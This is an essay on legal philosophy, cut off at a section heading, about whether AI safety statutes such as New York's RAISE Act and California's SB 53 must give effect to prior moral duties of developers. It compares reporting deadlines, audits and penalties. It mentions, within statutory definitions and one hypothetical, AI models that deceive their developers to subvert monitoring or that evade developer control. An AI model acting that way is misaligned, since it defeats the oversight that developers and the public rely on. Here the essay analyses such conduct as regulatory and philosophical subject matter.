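# Whether Mandatory AI Safety Duties Need a Moral Foundation or Can Rest on Legal Practice

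## The question and the safety duties now in law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is one of a handful of laws that place safety duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. Starting on 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, a company that has trained such a model must report any "critical safety incident" involving the model to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. This wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the act its present form.

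California and Illinois have similar statutes, and the European Union has its Artificial Intelligence Act, with a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. Elsewhere such duties are rare. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions where nobody trains frontier models. They found that only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

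The New York duty has two equally natural explanations. One is that the statute puts in writing a moral duty the companies already had. People who build dangerous things ought to speak up when those things go wrong, and the statute adds a deadline, a designated recipient and a fine. The other is that the legislature created the duty, since before the act nobody had to report anything to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. On this view, the government's need for information to oversee the companies is enough to justify the duty.

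The deadline is a problem for the first answer. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty that began only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders negotiated a 72-hour deadline and a duty that began once there was reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. It is hard to believe that what a developer morally owes the people its model might hurt changed during the negotiation. But morality could still be relevant. A moral duty might give a legislature its reason to set a deadline, even if it doesn't determine the exact number.

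### Four questions about one duty

The question of what mandatory AI safety duties rest on combines at least four questions, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

A rule is legally valid if it belongs to a legal system, whether or not it is good or just. The official record largely establishes that the reporting duty is valid. The legislature passed the bill, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. It replaced a version she had signed only three months earlier. The duty could also lose its validity quickly. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and DWT thinks the New York and California statutes could be prime targets. If a court struck down the reporting duty,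 it would cease to be law, but the people a runaway model might injure would be in as much danger as before.

New York's legislature attached its justification for the duty to the bill. It found that public authorities need prompt word of emerging risks. It also found that large developers already publish safety documents voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent or sufficient information, so the state has to make disclosure mandatory and standardized. These reasons concern what a government needs to know. Another finding is that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and a company could owe people that care without any statute. California's legislature made nearly the same findings, according to the copy of its statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both natural answers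 to the question of justification therefore appear in the official reasons, and neither legislature had to choose between them.

Commentators have tended to justify these duties by the government's need for information. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the California law, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who can act early and risk entrenching rules that don't work, or wait and leave people unprotected. In Ziosi's account, the law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks for later policy and by letting public bodies check what companies claim. This is a reasonable justification, and it does not include a claim that a company wrongs anyone by staying silent.

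If the duty is valid law and New York had good reason to enact it, is a developer morally obliged to obey it? Suppose a company catches one of its models deceiving the staff who monitor it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Engineers fix the fault the same afternoon, no one is hurt, and the company sincerely believes that a report would teach the state nothing. The act requires the report anyway. Even someone who thinks the act is excellent could be unsure whether, fine aside, the company does something wrong by not reporting.

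What will make companies report is a question more for social science than for philosophy. New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which companies become liable. Fear of that fine alone seems unlikely to make any company report. Companies might report to protect their reputations, because an employee could go to the authorities, or because people within the company believe it is right.

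The reporting duty covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but the penalty clause applies only to the large ones. A small company that fails to make a required report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act. John Austin, the nineteenth-century English jurist who defined a legal duty by the threat behind it, would have had trouble calling this a duty. Most legal philosophers since would call it one, and for them it is a plain example of how the existence of a duty is separate from the motive for complying with it.

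A speed limit illustrates all four questions. The 30 mph limit on a village road is valid because the council used its legal power to set it. It is justified because it protects the children who walk to school there. It is a well-known open question whether a driver alone on the road at three in the morning has any moral duty to obey it. Most drivers slow down to avoid being caught by the speed camera.

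The claim that safety law "needs" a moral foundation could mean any of four things: that without one the duty would not be law, that nobody could justify enacting it, that companies would have no moral reason to obey it, or that they would not obey it in practice. A person can accept any one of these and deny the others. The first is the hardest to believe in its simple form, because the New York duty will become law on a date written into a bill. Most of the disagreement is about whether a moral foundation is needed to justify the duty or to give companies a moral reason to obey it.

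### Legal duties, moral duties and duties owed to someone

A legal duty is a requirement that a legal system imposes on someone, whatever its moral merit, such as the duty to put money in a parking meter. A moral duty holds on moral grounds. If you have promised to drive a friend to hospital on Tuesday, you ought to do it even if no statute requires it. Both kinds of duty often apply to the same act, such as stealing a bicycle. Philosophers call a moral duty "prior" when it holds before any law requires the same thing. The dispute over foundations is largely about how much legal duties depend on prior moral duties.

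The legal duties in the RAISE Act vary widely in how closely they match moral duties that existed before it. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Almost anyone would say that it ought to do that anyway, and probably sooner. But the act also forbids a large developer to operate its models in New York without a current disclosure statement listing its business names, office addresses and certain owners. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Before the act, developers had no moral duty to disclose their office addresses. The duty to report within 72 hours falls somewhere between these two, so it is a better test than either.

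Some duties, legal or moral, are directed, meaning that they are owed to a particular person. If Ben borrows fifty pounds from Ann, he owes her a duty to repay it. She can demand the money or release him from the debt. If he never pays, he has wronged her in particular and should apologise to her. Other duties are undirected, meaning that they are not owed to any particular person. A driver on an empty road has a legal duty to keep to the speed limit, and no neighbour can release him from it. Most accounts of morality include undirected duties too. A well-off person ought to give something to charity, but no single charity can complain that she has wronged it by giving to a different one.

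Directed duties and rights come in pairs. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out the relation in 1913, and the standard form of it is short:

*X* owes *Y* a duty to do *A* if, and only if, *Y* has a right against *X* that *X* do *A*.

"Ben owes Ann repayment" and "Ann has a right to repayment from Ben" describe the same relation. This equivalence is useful because an argument about Ann's right can be restated as an argument about Ben's duty without losing anything. It applies only when the duty is owed to someone. An undirected duty is owed to no one in particular, so it does not logically imply that anyone holds a corresponding right.

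### What the four laws require

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A *frontier developer* has trained or begun to train a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model built from broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Whether it is fair to single out a few companies by these thresholds is a separate question from what the laws require.

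These statutes define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

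A *critical safety incident*, the thing that a company must report, is any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

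Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. Stealing a model's weights, for example, is not in itself a reportable incident if nobody has been hurt as a result. The list as written is therefore narrower than the phrase "safety incident" suggests.

The Illinois law is the newest. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to legislate and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The details below follow the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The National Law Review's summary of the signed law matches it on deadlines, audits, penalties and who may sue. The EU entries describe the act as adopted in 2024 and the code of practice as published in July 2025.

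| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with more duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
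| **What to report, and by when** | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same incidents, within 72 hours of determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | The same incidents, within 72 hours of grounds for reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Act: serious incidents, "without undue delay". Code: first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
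| **Assessment or audit** | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at each release, and every three months for internal use | As California | As California, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks. Code: outside evaluators in most cases |
| **Penalty** | Large developers only: up to $1 million per violation | Large developers only: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | As New York | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
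| **Who may sue** | Attorney General; covered employees over retaliation | Attorney General; no private suit | Attorney General; no private suit | European Commission enforces; the act creates no private suit |
| **Text** | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689; code of practice, safety and security chapter |

Readers who have seen other figures for New York were probably looking at the version of the act that Hochul signed in December 2025, which the legislature later replaced. A Mondaq summary of that version gives penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also describes a coverage test based on the cost of computing and a much broader definition of an incident, which could include a model acting on its own without a user's request. The current act has none of these provisions. Summaries of the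 current act can also mislead. DWT describes fines "starting at" $1 million for a first violation, but under the statute $1 million is the most a court can impose for one.

The assessment duties are less demanding than they first appear. In all three states, a large developer must write and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. The statutes list the topics, but the company decides most of the content, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as a concern. Violating the framework carries a penalty, so each company writes part of its own legal obligations. The Illinois audit is similarly limited. The auditor, who may have no financial interest in the developer, reports on the quality of the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the framework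 and disclosure rules, but does not have to certify whether the model is safe.

New York and California also let a developer choose to meet a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, once the responsible state office has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a similar arrangement. Allowing this substitution makes sense if the purpose is to get information to public authorities by some reliable route. It fits less well with the idea that the exact duty in the statute copies one that developers already had.

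The European rules differ from the American ones in kind as well as in detail. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, note that neither "catastrophic risk" nor "critical safety incident" has a direct counterpart in the EU regime. The same comparison found that the reporting rules have no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no route for escalating a case because its harm would be irreversible. Still, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. When legislatures copy one another this closely, agreement among their statutes is weak evidence that each independently found the same moral duty.

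### To whom a developer owes a report

If a large developer in California hides a critical safety incident, the statute allows only the Attorney General to sue for the penalty. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also reads the statute as giving no private right of action for non-compliance, except to whistleblowing employees.

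The exception concerns "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If the company retaliates against such an employee for disclosing a danger, she can sue and seek an injunction, and the court may award her attorney's fees if she wins. The duty not to retaliate is a textbook directed legal duty, because the company owes it to her and wrongs her by breaking it, and the statute lets her enforce it herself.

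An ordinary resident of Sacramento, by contrast, cannot sue over the missing report and has no power to excuse the company's failure to file it. Even if the company had filed it, she could not have demanded to read it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. She may submit a report of her own, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary once a year. If the company owes her the report, the statute gives her very few rights over it.

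Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a right-holder. H. L. A. Hart held that a legal right belongs to whoever can enforce or waive the corresponding duty. By that test, the report is owed to the state, if it is owed to anybody. Joseph Raz held instead that a person has a right when one of her interests is reason enough to hold someone else to a duty. Everyone in Sacramento has an interest in not being killed by a runaway model, but one resident's interest in a confidential filing to an agency probably doesn't justify the whole reporting system by itself. The system more likely rests on millions of such interests taken together, and then no individual obviously holds the right.

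All three state laws leave existing duties and remedies in place, so if a model injures the resident, she can still bring any negligence claim she would have had before. The duty to take care not to injure her is owed to her. The duty to file the report is separate and can be breached even when no one is injured.

This matters because much of the philosophical writing on whether law needs a moral foundation is about rights, especially human rights in international law. A typical claim is that a legal right is justified only if its holder already has a matching moral right. This claim is easy to extend to directed duties. If Ann's legal right to repayment needs a matching moral right, then Ben's legal duty to repay her needs a matching moral duty. But the reporting duty has no agreed right-holder, so the claim could mean two things. The duty might be justified only if the developer already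 had a moral duty to report, or only if the people the law protects already had some moral right, perhaps a right not to be exposed to reckless danger, which the reporting duty helps to secure.

These demands are very different. Many places require a doctor who diagnoses measles to notify the health authorities. The patient's neighbours plausibly have a moral claim that others not carelessly infect them, and notification helps to protect it. But the doctor has infected nobody, and before the law existed she may not have owed the neighbours anything like notification. Her legal duty passes the test about the people protected but may well fail the test about the person bound. An AI developer's position is somewhat different because it built the system that might do the harm. Anyone who thinks the reporting duty needs a moral duty behind it will want to start from that difference.

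## The view that safety law must give effect to prior moral duties

A company that builds a system capable of killing people seems to owe those people something even before any law requires it. Some conclude that a state can justify a safety duty only by showing that it gives effect to moral duties or rights that already existed. Because this is a claim about justification, someone who holds it can agree that New York's reporting duty will be valid law on 1 January 2027 whatever its merits, and needn't think that companies will report out of conscience.

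Part of the case for the view is that a legal duty requires people to do something, rather than charging them for not doing it. A developer that pays a fine for hiding an incident has not bought permission to hide it, because the statute required a report and the fine is for failing to make one. The legal philosopher Samantha Besson, in *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, argues that law has the authority it claims only if the reasons it gives people match moral reasons that apply to them independently of the law. Her subject is human rights law, but the argument seems to apply more widely. If a developer had no moral reason to tell anyone about a model that had escaped its control, a statute requiring it to do so would look more like a threat than a duty.

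Moral duties are also harder to set aside than ordinary reasons. In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law* (2019), the philosopher John Tasioulas gives the example of getting up early. The pleasure of staying in bed can outweigh most reasons for getting up, but not a promise to be at a morning meeting. If reporting an incident is like keeping a promise, a developer can't excuse its failure to report by saying that a report would have delayed a product launch.

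Tasioulas also thinks that a background morality gives critics a standard for judging laws. Laws are the work of fallible people, and he calls it "idolatry" to confuse them with morality. New York replaced its definition of a safety incident within three months, and anyone who wants to say whether the new one is better needs a standard other than the statute. An opponent could reply that the number of injuries each version would prevent is a good standard, and that applying it requires no view about what developers owe anybody.

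### Three claims, from strongest to weakest

Most of the careful work on this view concerns international human rights law, the body of treaties that gives everyone legal rights such as the right not to be tortured. In *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), Buchanan named the strongest claim in that debate the Mirroring View and rejected it.

Andrea Sangiovanni (2016), in *Are Moral Rights Necessary for the Justification of International Legal Human Rights?*, states the view as the claim that a moral right is both necessary and sufficient to justify a legal human right. The two rights can be related in three ways. They may have the same content, as with the legal and moral rights against torture. The legal right may specify the moral one, as freedom of the press specifies freedom of expression. Or the legal right may be a means of protecting the moral one, as a right to vote might protect people's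 equal status. Buchanan's own version, quoted in Cruft's *Human Rights Law Without Natural Moral Rights* (2015), is the more cautious claim that justifying a legal human right "typically" involves showing that a corresponding moral right exists.

To extend the Mirroring View to New York's reporting duty, someone would have to find a moral right of the people at risk that the duty copies, specifies or serves. The duty might specify a right to a prompt warning, or it might serve a right not to be exposed to reckless danger. Both are better candidates than a moral right to have developers file reports with the Department of Financial Services, which is not a serious candidate.

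The sufficiency half of the view is easy to refute. Sangiovanni points out that people have a general moral right not to be lied to, but that it would be absurd to conclude that international law must protect them from every lie. The claim still fails if it is restricted to especially basic moral rights. Sangiovanni adds in a note that until we know how a legislature would turn a moral right into law and what would follow, the right gives us only some reason to legislate, which other reasons may outweigh. Buchanan rejects the necessity half as well, arguing that one person's interests can rarely justify the large and expensive duties that legal rights bring.

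Sangiovanni defends the necessity half in a weaker form, which he calls the Grounding View. The difference is easier to see with the two side by side:

- Mirroring View: a legal right *L* is justified if, and only if, there is a moral right *M* that *L* copies, specifies or serves.
- Grounding View: a legal right *L* is justified only if some moral right *M* is an essential part of the rationale for *L*.

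The Grounding View leaves room for other considerations to do much of the work, and the two rights may differ in content. (Readers who go to the literature should know that Buchanan at first used "Grounding View" as his name for the Mirroring View, as Besson notes.)

A natural way to test whether a law's rationale depends on a moral right is to remove the right and see whether what remains would still justify the law. The usual rationale for the reporting duty is that the government needs information, which at first seems not to depend on anyone's moral rights. But a defender of the Grounding View will ask why the government needs it. If the answer is "to stop models from killing people", then the rationale still depends on people's right not to be killed through someone else's carelessness.

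This is a good reply, but it proves less than it seems to. The opponent can say that people's *interest* in staying alive is enough, and that nobody has to settle whether it amounts to a right. The reply also isn't available for some legal duties. Many countries, for example, fine people who refuse to fill in the census, which is useful, but it's hard to name the moral right it protects. The census is a problem for anyone who applies the Grounding View to every legal duty, though not for Sangiovanni's claim, which is about human rights law.

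One can also give up mirroring and still keep moral rights central to justifying the content of legal rights. Besson does this by allowing the law to create moral rights as well as reflect them. She argues that there was no right to take part in democratic elections before elections existed, but that once the institution exists, the right is a genuine moral right. If she is right, a developer's moral duty to report might begin with the statute. The legal duty would then have a moral counterpart but no *prior* one, which is less than most people who ask for a moral foundation have in mind.

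Tasioulas argues that every coherent department of law, taken as a whole rather than rule by rule, has a characteristic point. On one theory, for example, the point of contract law is to uphold promises. Courts refuse to enforce trivial promises and may enforce some agreements that nobody would ordinarily call promises, but promising remains central. Judges who reshaped contract law to maximise wealth would distort it. Tasioulas's version for human rights law, which he calls the formative aim thesis, is that human rights law exists to put universal moral rights into practice by assigning the same legal rights to every human being, but only "insofar as it is appropriate" to use international law for that purpose. Any other aims it has must be subordinate or supplementary to this one.

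This is the least demanding of the three claims when applied to a single rule, because a rule can belong to human rights law without matching any moral right. Cruft finds it plausible that Tasioulas is among the philosophers who assume the Mirroring View. Tasioulas denies this, citing the words "insofar as it is appropriate."

Extended to AI safety law, the thesis would be that this law exists to give effect to moral duties developers already owe the people their models could hurt, so far as law is a suitable means. The extension needs further argument. Human rights law works by giving individuals rights, but the state AI laws give almost no one rights. Tasioulas also observes that many other areas of law protect human rights without sharing human rights law's distinctive aim, and that one of them, the law on the use of force, may well protect them best. AI safety law could likewise protect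 people's moral rights while having some other aim, such as keeping the government informed. The best evidence for the extension is the New York legislature's finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

### How "warn promptly" becomes "within 72 hours"

Tasioulas accepts that the law may require less than morality does, for two kinds of reason. Some moral matters, such as whether a couple divides the housework fairly, are outside the law's proper scope. With others, legislation would do no good or would make things worse. An engineer who suspects that a colleague's safety test was sloppy probably ought to say so. But a statute that required engineers to report every such suspicion to the state would produce more reports than the state office could handle, and it might discourage engineers from writing their suspicions down.

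The law may also require more than morality does. Tasioulas accepts legal rights that help people comply with moral ones, even where the two have no content in common. This could justify New York's rule that large developers must register their office addresses. Nobody had a moral right to know the addresses, but officials need to know whom to contact when they receive an alarming report.

The 72-hour deadline is instead an example of what philosophers call specification, or *determinatio*. Thomas Aquinas compared it to the work of a builder, who has to turn the general idea of a house into a house of some particular shape. Morality requires someone who learns that her product endangers people to warn promptly. That requirement already rules out losing control of a model in March and waiting until November to report it, even if the developer was busy. At the other extreme, a rule requiring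 a report within ten minutes would produce reports from people who don't yet know what happened.

Between these extremes, a sensible person might choose one day, three days, a week, or perhaps fifteen days for a fault that is no longer dangerous. Moral reasoning doesn't single out one of them. Someone still has to choose, because without a common deadline the state can't tell a late report from one that is still being written, and companies can't tell whether they have done enough. New York's legislature chose 72 hours. Tasioulas describes this last step, choosing among the options that reason leaves open, as a collective act of will.

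The bargaining between Governor Hochul and the legislature is therefore no objection to the moral view. The two sides could bargain over which acceptable deadline to adopt without supposing that this changed what developers owed. California and New York can also have different deadlines without either being mistaken. But legislators may choose only within the acceptable range. Fifteen days would be far too slow for an incident that is about to kill someone, and California's statute has a separate 24-hour rule for that case.

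Specification can also settle who has to act. Suppose one company's model causes trouble while running on a second company's servers inside a third company's app. Any of the three could sensibly report it, and the law can choose which one must.

However, it can't explain the whole reporting duty. A moral duty to warn is naturally a duty to tell the people in danger, but California's statute has the developer report in confidence to a state office. Confidential reporting is hard to describe as a more precise way of warning those people. Tasioulas would have to defend the requirement as a means of protecting them, which his thesis permits.

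### What a developer owes before any statute

This helps to justify the AI laws only if developers already had moral duties for the laws to give effect to. Even an important interest does not automatically give anyone a duty. Tasioulas lists three conditions for an interest to give rise to a duty. It must be possible to comply with the duty, it must not impose excessive burdens on the person bound or on others, and it must be generally consistent with other people's rights. He adds that market price alone does not measure a burden, so a company can't escape a duty just by showing that it costs money. It is a further question whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can have moral duties at all. In *Are Human Rights Anything More than Legal Conventions?*, Tasioulas describes the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out responsibilities that apply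 to corporations apart from any legal obligations.

The duty that developers most plausibly have is not to impose unreasonable risks on other people. Its ground is everyone's interest in not being killed or injured. It can't be a duty to impose no risk, because then nobody could drive a car. The American judge Learned Hand offered a well-known test of carelessness in 1947. Someone is careless if she omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the loss *L* it would cause:

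*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and a safeguard would remove that chance. The expected loss is $100,000. Hand's test requires the developer to install the safeguard if it costs $40,000, but not if it costs $5 million.

Nobody can estimate *P* confidently for frontier models, so the test decides fewer cases than it appears to. Many moral philosophers also object to it in principle, because it lets small benefits to many people justify a grave risk to a few. The duty is also limited when the harm results from someone else's choice. If a terrorist gets a model to help him build a weapon, he bears most of the blame. But a developer that releases a model without obvious safeguards has still done something wrong, just as a pharmacist has who leaves the poisons cabinet unlocked.

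People can't take reasonable care against dangers they have never looked for, so they have a duty to find out about them. Philosophers have discussed this duty mainly under the heading of culpable ignorance. In a 1983 article with that title, Holly Smith imagined a doctor who treats a premature baby with too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know the treatment was dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals. Smith called his failure to read them the "benighting act" because it left him ignorant of the danger. Philosophers have long disputed whether he is to blame for the injury itself or only for neglecting the reading. This dispute matters less than it might for developers, since on either view the doctor should have kept up with the journals. A company that releases a powerful model without testing it for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position,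 except that there may be no journal that describes the dangers, so the company has to run the tests itself.

The duty to find out applies to people who are going to act. A developer that trains a model and deletes it the next day owes nobody an evaluation of how the model would have behaved in public use. The duty also requires further testing only when there is reason to suspect danger and the test's benefits would outweigh its burdens. Some tests are themselves dangerous. For example, measuring exactly how much a model could help someone make a pathogen may involve producing instructions that nobody should have.

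Third, a developer that finds a danger it has created ought to warn the people exposed to it. A passer-by who notices a house on fire ought to raise the alarm if she easily can. A neighbour whose bonfire started the fire has a much stronger duty, and must accept more trouble and embarrassment to fulfil it. An AI developer is in the neighbour's position, unlike the doctor who diagnoses measles but has infected nobody.

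A warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a seller who discovers a danger after the sale has a duty to warn only if, among other conditions, it can identify the people to be warned and they can act on the warning. A runaway AI model may put everyone at risk, and most people could do nothing about it. Telling an authority that can act may then be the best way to fulfil the duty, which gives a state office some claim to be the proper recipient even without a statute. But if the developer has fixed the fault and nobody is in danger, it has nobody left to warn. It might still have a reason to tell other developers whose models could have the same fault, but that would be a duty to help, which usually demands less than a duty to remedy a problem one has caused.

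### Negative human rights as a common basis

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) make the fullest attempt to base AI regulation on rights. They argue that advanced AI systems will face situations that no rule-writer foresaw, so the systems need general principles for recognising harmful behaviour. If international regulation is to enforce those principles, most countries must already accept them. "Human values" don't meet this requirement because people disagree about them.

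Their candidate is negative human rights, which protect people from interference, as opposed to positive rights, which entitle people to something such as an education. They would begin with rights that are already widely accepted, including the right to life and the protection of property. As further evidence of agreement, they cite a review of 84 published lists of AI principles, 60 of which included avoiding harm.

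Bajgar and Horenovsky use courts to make the rights precise. In their definition, a behaviour complies with human rights if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does, based on a convention listing the protected rights. An AI system would learn to predict these judgments and discard any plan the adjudicators would probably condemn. Respecting human rights then becomes a classification task, a kind of problem that machine-learning researchers know how to work on. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they offer a framing and no concrete technical solution, that it solves only part of the safety problem, and that some of their arguments assume future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their own actions.

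*Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an earlier essay by the same two authors, contains the proposal that matters most for developers. It would legally oblige producers of autonomous AI systems to prevent violations of negative human rights and make them liable when violations occur. More specific rules would remain, because companies need predictability, but the general obligation would cover harms that those rules miss. The attraction is easy to see, given gaps in existing law. The American statutes, for example, do not address stolen model weights until somebody has been hurt.

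But this is not quite a moral foundation, because Bajgar and Horenovsky expressly decline to give a moral argument for human rights. They rely instead on what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious, ethical and political convictions support the same protections for different reasons. Tasioulas would say that both a consensus and a court can be mistaken. If a behaviour counts as a violation only because the adjudicators would call it one, no one can say that they got it wrong.

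The proposal also gives less support to reporting duties than its title suggests. A right not to be killed gives a developer a duty not to kill, but filing a report is a separate positive act, justified as a means of preventing deaths. Someone who cared about preventing deaths but had no theory of rights could make the same argument equally well. In one respect the proposal goes beyond the moral duties it resembles, because an obligation to *prevent* violations, with liability for failure, sounds stricter than a duty to take reasonable care. A developer can take reasonable care and still fail to prevent a violation.

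### Law used merely for social control

If safety law must give effect to moral duties, some possible safety laws should fail to do so. Tasioulas gives an example from criminal law, whose point, on one view, is to condemn and punish certain moral wrongs of public concern. On that view, legislators misuse criminal law when they prohibit conduct simply as a means of social control, without asking whether the conduct is wrong. He thinks critics have plausibly argued that both the United States and the United Kingdom have done this on a large scale in recent decades, and he cites the legal philosopher Douglas Husak's *Overcriminalization* (2008).

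Something similar could happen with AI. A legislature that wanted to make a few powerful companies more obedient could, in the name of safety, require paperwork too complicated for anyone to get entirely right, then threaten penalties whenever a company annoyed it.

It is less clear whether the warning applies to the actual AI laws, because the American ones impose civil penalties. Husak's argument depends on punishment being special because the state deliberately makes the offender suffer and publicly condemns her, which people have a right not to undergo without a very good justification. The RAISE Act does not send executives to prison for late reports. Civil law also contains many legitimate duties that forbid conduct that was not previously wrong, such as driving on the left before there was a rule about which side of the road to use.

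Even so, a penalty labelled civil can be severe and condemnatory. A civil penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation is larger than many criminal fines, and a headline that a company broke an AI safety law will sound like condemnation to most readers. The warning should therefore apply in proportion to how severe and how condemnatory a penalty is. A state needs little moral wrongdoing to justify a modest charge for late paperwork, but a good deal more to justify treating a company as though it had recklessly endangered the public. New York's penalties roughly fit this pattern, since the daily charge for a missing disclosure statement is far smaller than the maximum fine for hiding an incident.

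### What the formative aim thesis still excludes

Tasioulas's thesis may be too accommodating to exclude any legal rule. He allows a rule to be narrower or broader than morality, or to have no content in common with it, provided that the rule ultimately helps give effect to morality, and a clever lawyer could argue that almost any disclosure rule does.

Under the thesis, some rules fail because of their rationale or effects rather than their content. A reporting duty would fail if its only real use was to give officials commercially valuable information about foreign developers, even if its wording matched New York's. A duty would also fail if it reduced compliance with the moral duties it was supposed to serve.

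Tasioulas takes this second possibility seriously. He discusses Beth Simmons's finding that human rights treaties do most to improve the conduct of countries that are moderately democratic or moving towards democracy. Andrew Guzman and Katerina Linos found cases in which countries with strong records slipped back after joining. The result may be a "race to the middle", though Tasioulas notes that its existence is controversial. Similarly, a careful AI developer that used to publish more than the law now requires might cut its disclosures back to the statutory list. Comparing what companies published before and after each law took effect would show whether this happens.

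Guzman and Linos suggested that standards too high for any country to meet would remove the risk of backsliding. Tasioulas disagrees because, if nobody can comply fully, everyone has to choose which parts to obey, and they may choose badly. He imagines a state that pays for cosmetic surgery, which its health obligations mention only as an aspiration, but neglects secondary schools, which people have a right to. A developer facing an impossible list of safety requirements could make the same mistake by perfecting its reports and leaving its engineers no time to fix safety problems.

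Gopal Sreenivasan doubts that failing Tasioulas's test shows a law to be unjustified. Tasioulas regards legal human rights that give effect to no moral right as unjustified. In *Whither and Whether with the Formative Aim Thesis* (2021), Sreenivasan examines several ways of supporting that inference and argues that none succeeds, so each legal right needs its own detailed assessment, which may or may not mention moral rights. He defends the same conclusion in *Legal Human Rights, as Distinct from Moral Ones* (2025). Applied to AI, his point would be that a reporting duty that doesn't fit with the rest of safety law could still be a good idea, perhaps as a way of collecting economic statistics, and the formative aim thesis would then show only that the duty belonged in a different statute.

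Tasioulas's best reply is that theories that justify legal rights by interests or other values often fall back on moral rights when someone asks how far the law must go in securing those values. Governments could always use more information about AI. If their need for it were enough to justify a legal duty, a state could demand not just reports within 72 hours but a live feed of everything that happens inside every developer's systems. A moral duty is limited because it can't be excessively burdensome.

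An opponent can answer that ordinary cost-benefit analysis also has a stopping point, when another report would cost more than it is worth. Tasioulas could object that a demand might be worth its cost to society and still be unfair to the company that has to meet it. That seems right, but it shows only that morality limits what the state may demand of a developer. Tasioulas needs to show that the developer must already have owed some part of what the state demands, and unfairness doesn't establish this, since taxes can be unfairly high even though nobody owed them before the law imposed them.

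## The view that a justified legal duty can require more than any prior moral duty

In *The Heart of Human Rights*, Buchanan argues that some of the most important treaty rights bring duties far larger than any one person's interests could justify, and that governments may still have good moral reasons to accept those duties. He thinks much of human rights law resembles a petrol tax, which few people consider unjustified merely because it created a new obligation. His argument is about what justifies a legal duty, which is a separate question from whether the people it binds are morally obliged to obey it.

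The *added part* of a legal duty is whatever it requires beyond any prior moral duty of the person it binds. If a company morally had to report a dangerous fault within a week, and a statute gave it three days, the added part would be the four-day reduction in the deadline. If Buchanan is right, a legal duty can have a very large added part and still be fully justified.

### Why no one person is important enough

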